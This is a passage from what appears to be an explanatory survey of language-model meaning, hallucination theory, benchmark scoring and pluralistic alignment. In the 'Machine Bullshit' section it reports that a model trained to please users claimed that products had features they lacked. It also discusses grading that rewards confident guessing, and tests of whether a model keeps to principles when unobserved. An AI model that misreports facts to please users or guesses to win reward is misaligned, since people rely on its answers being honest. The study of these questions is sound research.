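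Text can reveal these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that supports this view. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the red-green-blue values of a few colour words, then asked for the values of other colours. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that it had learned from text how colours relate to each other and needed only a few examples to match them to numbers.

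Relations between words do not by themselves tie those words to the world. If someone swaps "left" and "right" throughout a consistent description of a town, the description stays consistent. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts are possible, so something else must pick out the one that fits our world. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine, so it is not enough for a model to place similar words close together.

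For many factual questions, this gap matters less than it seems. A model that has learned how "Canberra", "capital" and "Australia" are related can answer correctly whether or not its "Canberra" refers to the city. Text alone fails when nobody has written the fact down, or when the fact changed after training. The octopus may know from B's messages that the island has coconut palms, but it can't know that a storm felled them last night. In that case it lacks information, which a search tool or a camera can supply.

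### Links to the world beyond text

Most people have never had contact with enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because other people have. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is one more link in such a chain of testimony. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey published in 2026, attributes a similar view to Mandelkern and Linzen and gives the example of the mathematician Peano. We can refer to him because we belong to a community that has long used his name.

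Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a representation also needs a standard by which it can be wrong. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex to respond to edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. In pretraining, a model's only standard is whether it predicted the next token, which is a fact about text. Training on human feedback adds another standard, because raters rank answers partly by truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training gives the model the function of stating truths, so a false answer counts as a misrepresentation, but they do not claim that the model understands anything.

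Raters are the weak point because they can reward only what they believe or like. A model trained on their rankings may acquire the function of pleasing them rather than getting facts right. Rewards from checked results, such as code that passes its tests, don't depend on anyone's opinion. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's criteria, these rewards should connect a model more firmly to something outside the text, but they are available only for subjects where results can be reliably checked.

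A model that accepts photographs can pick out a coconut, which the octopus could not. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are enough for reference. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, ties one set of internal representations to another, and nothing in that training gives it the function of describing the world correctly. A robot body isn't enough either. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never train the language model. Likewise, a result from a search tool corrects the current answer, but it changes the model itself only if developers train on the outcome.

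Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that go beyond form. Their argument therefore does not cover an assistant trained on images, human ratings and checked results. Researchers were divided even before such training became common. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

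### Indifference to truth

Even if a model's words refer to real things, there may be nothing steering it towards saying what is true of them. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from bullshitters, who pay no attention to it. In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They call bullshit "soft" when speakers are merely indifferent to truth and "hard" when speakers also mean to mislead their audience about their own aims.

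"ChatGPT is bullshit" confidently claims that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, and it was designed to produce text that resembles human writing. Either way, it is indifferent to truth, even when its answers are correct.

Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, objects that a thing without intentions may not be saying anything. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" are not greeting anyone. She proposes a definition that machines can meet, on which a model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Whether a model bullshits then depends on how developers build it. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November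 its answer to the same prompt was that no such incident was on record. One prompt cannot show that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but researchers can investigate whether a model meets her definition by studying its mechanism.

The claim about design is also dated. *The Polite Liar* (2025) restates the charge in terms of reward, counting any system whose reward ignores truth as bullshitting, even if no agent is behind it. By that standard, a model rewarded for correct solutions to maths problems is not bullshitting about maths, though it may still be when it states someone's birthday.

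Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into a number:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model internally assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An honest model, which asserts the statements it rates as likely, scores near 0 even when those statements are false. A consistent liar, which asserts the statements it rates as unlikely, also scores near 0. A model whose assertions are uncorrelated with these probabilities scores 1.

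They also tested a shopping assistant on 3,600 scenarios. The assistant's information either showed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. The table gives the percentage of cases where Llama-3-8B, a small open model, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after the model was trained to satisfy users.

| Information given to the assistant | Before | After |
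|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The architecture was the same throughout, so training caused the change. Before that training, the model's claims followed the facts fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are indifferent to truth by nature. The result fits the reward-based version of the charge much better. Liang and colleagues add that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it. This conclusion depends on their method of inferring a model's beliefs from its token probabilities. Whether models have a reliable internal signal of truth is a separate experimental question.

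Frankfurt's charge of indifference to truth applies only to statements that are supposed to be true. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion does, so an empty apology can't be faulted on that ground. If calling a poem beautiful expresses a response to it instead of stating a fact, critics need a different argument for that case too.

### What a judgement of taste or value requires

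*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model has no standpoint from which to judge. People judge by their values and goals, their judgments show what they care about, and they can lose relationships or their livelihood if they are wrong. A model's "judgment" is only a probability distribution over the next token, and the model can defend it only by generating more plausible text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that good answers to moral problems do not show moral understanding or concern, and that a model's moral decisions do not affect its own life as a person's do. On this view, a model that recommends vegetarianism is echoing what people have written.

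But people have written on both sides, so repeating what they wrote doesn't by itself explain why a model gives one answer and not the other. People also pick up many of their tastes and values from others, and these are still their own. The argument treats three separate claims as one: that a model has no preferences, that it has no reasons for them, and that it is not entitled to voice them.

In the weakest sense, preferring one poem to another means reliably choosing it. The choice should stay the same when somebody reverses the order of the poems or hints at a favourite, whereas a model that only echoes its prompt should change its answer. A model that ranks poem A above B and B above C should also rank A above C, and it should favour the same poems when it picks them for an anthology as when it praises them. Researchers can test all of this, and they have begun to measure the opinions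 that models express.

In a richer sense, a preference involves feeling, such as being moved by the poem. Choices alone cannot establish that a system has such feelings, because a system without them could make the same choices. It is also unclear why feeling and personal stakes should go together. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) cites Kant's view that a true judgement of beauty rests on "disinterested pleasure", free of any interest in the object's usefulness or existence. On this account, a lack of personal stakes would not hinder a model's judgement of beauty, but an inability to feel pleasure would.

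Having a standpoint includes holding it for reasons. Suppose a model's output expresses a preference for a poem because of its plain language. If that is the real reason, rewriting the poem in ornate language should weaken the preference, and changing the poet's name should not. People's explanations of their own tastes may fail this test too. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) looked inside 14 models and found that they could usually classify a matter as one of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence, but the parts that produced the good-or-bad verdict did not distinguish among these standards. So correctly classifying something as a matter of taste does not show that the classification shaped the model's verdict.

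*Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether an AI could have what the philosopher John Rawls called a sense of justice, which means acting out of commitment to principles and not merely in line with them. Rawls contrasted committed citizens with those who comply only while it suits them and may stop when the balance of power shifts. This contrast suggests testing whether a model keeps to a principle when breaking it would bring a higher reward, or when nobody seems to be watching. If the model broke the principle, its compliance would be only conditional, but if it kept to the principle, it might be committed or might simply have a strong habit.

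The claim that a model is not entitled to give a verdict is about what a speaker ought to have before giving one, so no experiment can settle it alone. The requirements vary with the subject. It is odd to call a soup delicious without having tasted it, and a model has only other people's reports of soup, but it has the whole text of a poem. A personal stake cannot be a general requirement, since courts remove judges who have a stake in the case. Accountability is a better candidate. A friend who gives reckless advice about a marriage can be blamed and make amends, whereas the blame for a model's advice would have to fall on its developer or whoever deployed it.

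A model can give some kinds of help with contested questions without being entitled to a view of its own. It can work out what follows from a person's values without sharing them, as a good adviser can for a client.

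## The case that training statistics and grading cause the falsehoods

A model trained only on text can learn that Canberra is Australia's capital but may still make up a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to statistics and incentives. They prove that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true, and argue that the usual way of grading models then encourages them to keep making such statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment.

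### Writing a statement and judging one

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text, and the proof that it leads to errors concerns models that do this well. Models that do it badly can avoid errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free training set.

It compares writing with a simpler task, called Is-It-Valid. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. Half of the test items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text, and the other half are random picks from E. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible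 errors, the item gets the label "valid". Let errᵢᵢᵥ be the share of wrong labels, and let err be the probability that the model writes a false statement when it generates text. Then

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the text it is meant to match.

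Suppose the training text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the model has learned 80 of them. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. For each of the other 20 people, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model labels every statement about these people as false, including the 20 true ones. It gets a fifth of the valid half of the test wrong, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ 10%. It gives the 80 birthdays it knows a total probability of 80%, which matches their share of the text, so δ is zero. By the theorem, at least 19.7% of the statements it writes must be false. The actual figure is 19.9% rather than 20%, because the model guesses an unknown birthday correctly once in 365 tries.

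The factor of 2 is there because only half the test consists of valid statements, so not knowing 20% of them means getting only 10% of the test wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| allows for lucky guesses. It is small for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one, and large for true-or-false questions.

In the proof, a false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the model's error rate on the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements to which the model gives a low probability. A calibrated model must write below-threshold statements as often as they occur in the text. True ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of this output, so the rest must be false.

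A model can avoid these errors only by letting δ grow. If the model in the example replied "I don't know" whenever one of the 20 unknown people came up, it would make no errors. But everything it wrote would then be above the threshold, compared with 80% of the text, so δ would be 20% and the bound would disappear. Pretraining tends to reduce δ. Multiplying the probabilities of all the above-threshold statements by a common factor, then rescaling the total to 1, changes cross-entropy at an initial rate of exactly δ. Whenever δ isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind in the right direction lowers cross-entropy, and it is simple enough that training should find it. Base models do tend to be well calibrated, as GPT-4 was on multiple-choice questions before post-training.

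The comparison also shows why a model can be expected to make mistakes about birthdays but seldom about spelling. A model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern separates a true birthday from a false one.

The proof treats the model only as a set of probabilities, so it holds for any architecture and doesn't require next-token prediction. An architecture can still add errors. If a model has a high error rate on Is-It-Valid even with the best possible weights, then by the same inequality, it must also generate errors. The trigram model that could not distinguish between "her mind" and "his mind" is an example.

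Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Vempala, who presented their work in a December 2025 talk, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

### Facts that occur only once

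Applying the bound to birthdays requires knowing how many are missing from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of gap from the data themselves. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 recorded sightings are of species that appear in the record only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20%.

The singleton rate, sr, applies the same idea to facts. It is the number of people whose birthday the training data give exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is a random choice from a set of possible answers, unrelated to the answers about anyone else. With a probability of at least 99%, any method that learns from the N examples produces a model for which

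err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound depends on N as follows:

| Examples that state a birthday | Allowance for sampling | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none |
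| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, but this holds only approximately and only for very large samples. They also prove that some calibrated model can get close to that minimum. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear only once in its training data. These singletons matter because their number indicates how many other people's birthdays are missing from the data. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model must still give answers about as often as the text does.

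The singleton rate for country capitals is close to zero, so the bound allows a model to get them all right, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors and publishers repeat them on websites, CVs and publication lists, so few should be singletons, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks are less reliable than databases at storing titles. If so, the architecture could be at fault, which the singleton theorem cannot confirm or rule out.

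### Testing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate, which is the proportion of facts that occur only once in the training data. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before, trained on film facts such as an actor, a co-star, a title and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration, so a slope of less than one is consistent with the bound.

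They then trained four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. Bigram models have no attention, so the same result in both kinds of model supports the claim that the effect comes from the data and the objective.

They also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40% and left accuracy on direct questions roughly unchanged. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only repetition at the start reduced them, by 8 to 10%. How well the remedy worked therefore depended on the architecture, though the basic relationship held in every model.

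The models were small, and the facts were much tidier than those in real text. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem. A replication by a group with no such connection, on a model pretrained from scratch, would be stronger evidence.

### How far the assumptions hold

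The theorem assumes that training data contain no falsehoods, but real data do. This barely weakens the argument, because Kalai and colleagues expect realistic data to raise error rates.

The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. A fixed format ensures this for dates, but most facts can be worded in many ways. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), the original theorem by Kalai and Vempala counts all paraphrases of a statement as one. Calculating the singleton rate of a real corpus therefore requires deciding which sentences state the same fact. If a birthday appears once as "born on 4 March" and once as "her birthday is March 4", a program that compares wordings will count two singletons instead of one fact that appears twice.

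The assumption that facts are arbitrary suits birthdays but is a poor fit for many other facts. A person's name is a clue to their nationality, for example, and their job is a clue to what they studied. When a model can infer a missing fact from others, it will make fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests.

Finally, the theorem assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors when the assumption fails. But there could also be fewer errors if users ask mainly about famous people, because the missing birthdays would seldom come up.

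### Breadth against validity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion without counting singletons. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the results, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

For example, suppose a model has to continue a collection that contains 12, 24, 36 and 60 without being told the rule. If it writes only multiples of 12, its numbers will be valid under many possible rules, but it will miss most of the valid numbers if the rule is "even numbers". If it writes any even number, it will cover that rule fully but make mistakes if the rule is "multiples of 12". More examples would rule out some rules, but if the set of possible rules is rich enough, others always remain.

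A model can therefore avoid errors by giving up breadth. The repetition that Miao and Kearns used does this to some extent, because it makes a model favour the facts it has seen most. They warn that such a model may bring up those facts too often. Abstention also gives up breadth, but the user can see when it happens. This is often acceptable for an assistant that answers questions, since a user who is told "I don't know" can look elsewhere.

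### Why guessing pays

If post-training can remove hallucinations, something else must explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model's architecture or knowledge.

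Two OpenAI models show how this distorts a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

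Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking points off for errors, as some Indian entrance examinations do and the American SAT once did. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The examiner can thus choose the level of confidence at which it becomes worthwhile to answer:

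| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 points | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the third. To do so, it needs a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, cautions that the incentive doesn't give the model that estimate.

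### Do the tests that matter reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards they checked in 2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem. A grader could easily score "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains falsehoods.

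Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards has since stopped updating. Another leaderboard draws on HELM, a larger collection that includes some tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer. But those tests seldom supply the headline figures, and developers such as OpenAI and Google publish results on several of the nine when they release models.

The survey shows what the tests reward, but not that this reward made any model hallucinate. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, describes two ways it could. Developers may choose which model to release by its benchmark scores, or they may train a model directly on a benchmark's questions with the same all-or-nothing reward. His evidence for the second includes a study by Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two pairs of models and found that training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average.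 He also cites Yin and colleagues, who found that training models on school mathematics problems, without any tools, made them more likely to call tools that didn't exist.

Two experiments found that changing the reward used in training, without changing the architecture, can make models guess less. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model received one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for an error during training. Changing the penalty changed how cautious the models were on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

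Existing models also differ too much in how often they make up answers for their shared architecture to be the main cause. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbes and told them they could reply "NA" for an unknown species. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The comparison cannot separate the effect of grading from the effects of model size and other training.

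### Search, users and cost

Much of the statistical argument doesn't apply to a model that can search the web. The singleton theorem applies to a method that has only its N training examples, and a search supplies new information when the model is used. A birthday that appears in one obituary may be hard for a base model to recall, but a search engine can find it. Kalai and colleagues stress that the incentive to guess remains. If the search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", a made-up date has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Search also can't find a birthday that nobody has published, and it doesn't help with miscalculations.

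Some critics doubt that companies would want the remedy. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects to their effect on the experience of using a chatbot. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that assessing uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. The objection is commercial and doesn't dispute the diagnosis. It adds users' preferences and computing costs to the incentives that favour guessing. GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, shows that a company will sometimes release a model that often abstains.

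### Telling the model the score

Earlier tests had penalised errors without telling the model. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in the prompt, and doing so in established benchmarks instead of leaving it to special hallucination tests. They reasoned that a model can adapt to a penalty it knows, but that if the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model can be best for every possible penalty, and developers will argue about which one is fair.

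The 2026 version calls such a test an "open rubric" evaluation. It usually describes the rule as credit for abstaining, with 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. This gives the same incentives as the penalty, since the scores differ only in scale.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models to see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt it. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. The table shows average scores without and with this remedy.

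| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Told to always answer | Told that the threshold is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the remedy lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about that figure would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the remedy raised every score. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks because the models could not abstain there, so the remedy was instead to choose the better of two answers.

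All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the remedy, each scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than a program that always abstains.

Other tests found even less response to a stated penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty made it best to decline many of them, and *Honesty over Accuracy* calls leading models "effectively penalty-blind". Differences between the models or the questions may explain the gap with the *Nature* experiment better than wording does. These tests threatened a penalty and the *Nature* experiment offered credit, but Kalai and colleagues briefly compared the two wordings and found similar results.

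*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of post-training, to find out why models fail to follow the rule. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offered phrase rather than the threshold.

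A poor sense of their own confidence could not fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon gave the models both the threshold and the probability that a proposed answer was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. These models were much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, so larger models may do better.

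These failures are consistent with the incentive theory, which predicts that a model trained to answer everything will keep answering. They also show that adding a sentence to the prompt cannot replace training. Training can make a model more cautious overall, but making one model adjust to any threshold is harder. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models each trained with a single fixed penalty outperformed one that had to adapt to different penalties. Moon found that a model trained on two thresholds did not consistently follow others.

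By September 2026 some newer evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, gave credit for abstaining or penalised errors, and Anthropic had used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. But Ravikumar found that four long-established benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still gave abstention no credit. Researchers have also extended the scoring rule. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies how many examples a learner needs at a given threshold, and *UtilityBench* (2026) penalises some errors more than others, because a wrong dose of medicine does more harm than a wrong film date. Such differences in harm complicate open rubrics too. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so an assistant that follows every stated rule must still judge how much a mistake would matter.

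## The case that answers to subjective questions can be learned from people

Training a model by penalising wrong answers requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for questions like "Should I become a vegetarian?" Some researchers think models can still learn to handle such questions from the many judgements people have recorded in reviews, ratings and surveys. Some of them see good judgement as a pattern in past decisions that a model can learn like any other. Others think a contested question has no single right answer, so a model should accurately describe how people differ.

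### Judgement as a pattern

People often recognise quality or tone without being able to state a rule. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sarcasm. No keyword reliably marks it, and "Yeah, right" can be sincere, but a model that has processed many sarcastic remarks may pick up the cues. The same reasoning applies to any expert-judgement question. If informed judges agree more often than they would by chance, something must produce that agreement, and a model with enough examples could learn to predict it.

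Learning these answers from people assumes that their judgements follow a stable pattern. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to score business proposals as each of nine experts had. Fine-tuning on a few past scores raised exact agreement with one expert from 9% to 46%, but with another only from 18% to 22%. Adding an expert's written criteria, in a separate method that edits the model's weights, lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. That suggests much of their judgement was tacit, which favours learning from examples over learning from rules. However, the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may have been rationalisations.

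The experts also disagreed with each other. A model could learn to imitate all nine, but their scores would not show which of them to follow.

### Three forms of pluralism

Khurana and colleagues took their three standards for answers to contested questions from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), who call them forms of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with a city considering more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

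A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would explain all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Researchers can collect such answers from people and compare them with the model's:

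coverage = views on both lists / views on the people's list

validity = views on both lists / views on the model's list

If people hold five views and the model gives four, three of which match, coverage is 60% and validity is 75%. Both figures matter because a model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including some that nobody holds.

Steerable pluralism means answering from a perspective that the user requests, such as one that prioritizes people with limited mobility. The answer must represent that perspective faithfully, not just differ from the default. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy. A model might express support 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The change is in the right direction, but the error grows from 20 points to 25 because the model now exaggerates the group's support.

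Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. Asked about the streets many times, the model would favour a broad expansion in half its replies. One measure of the mismatch is total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |model's share − people's share|

A model that splits its answers 50%, 50% and 0% has a distance of ½ × (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. It omits the view of one resident in five, even though the distance may look small, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking for missing answers as well. Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, is also zero for a perfect match.

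The three forms suit different uses. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but a resident who asks once would get a single view, chosen partly by chance. They would probably learn more from an answer that set out all three positions.

### Disagreement as information

Each form of pluralism treats disagreement between people as something worth recording. Khurana and colleagues explain that the usual practice is to collect several labels for each item and keep only the majority label. If six out of ten readers call a comment offensive, it is labelled "offensive", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. The alternative is a soft label of 60%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability is also 60%, so ordinary training can teach a model how much people disagree if the data keep that information.

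Some disagreement is still noise, such as that caused by careless labelling or unclear instructions. Wu and Bodhwani add that asking the same people repeatedly helps separate differences between people from changes of mind.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which pushes a base model towards the mix of views in its corpus. Sorensen and colleagues therefore expect base models to have some distributional pluralism with respect to internet users. However, the model is matched to texts rather than people, so prolific writers are counted many times and people who never write online are left out.

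Preference training has a different goal. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B to a contested question, and 60 prefer A. Developers commonly fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

For this to equal 0.6, the gap r(A) − r(B) must be ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities, multiplied by a coefficient β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known result for the model that best balances reward and penalty:

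new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

If the starting model chooses A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore chooses A about 98% of the time. Other settings give different results:

| KL coefficient β | A's share if it starts at 50% | A's share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
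| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 100% |

Only β = 1 with an even start reproduces the raters' split. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority, and an uneven start carries the starting model's bias into the result. Without a penalty, even a 51–49 split would produce a model that always chooses A. Xiao and colleagues stress that this distortion occurs even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse. The formula describes the end point of training, so developers who stop early will get a milder distortion.

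Sharpening is useful when raters disagree because some of them are mistaken. If 60% of raters correctly choose Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that says Canberra 98% of the time is better than one that matches the raters' 60%. On a question about vegetarianism, the same training would almost eliminate an answer that 40% of the raters preferred.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the ideal result 60–40 again. The simplest version made one small model produce very unnatural text, because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish. They therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were plausible under the starting model. Compared with standard training, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

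### When raters want different things

A 60–40 split may mean that two groups of raters want different things. The reward model cannot represent this if it receives the answers but no information about who compared them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the others.

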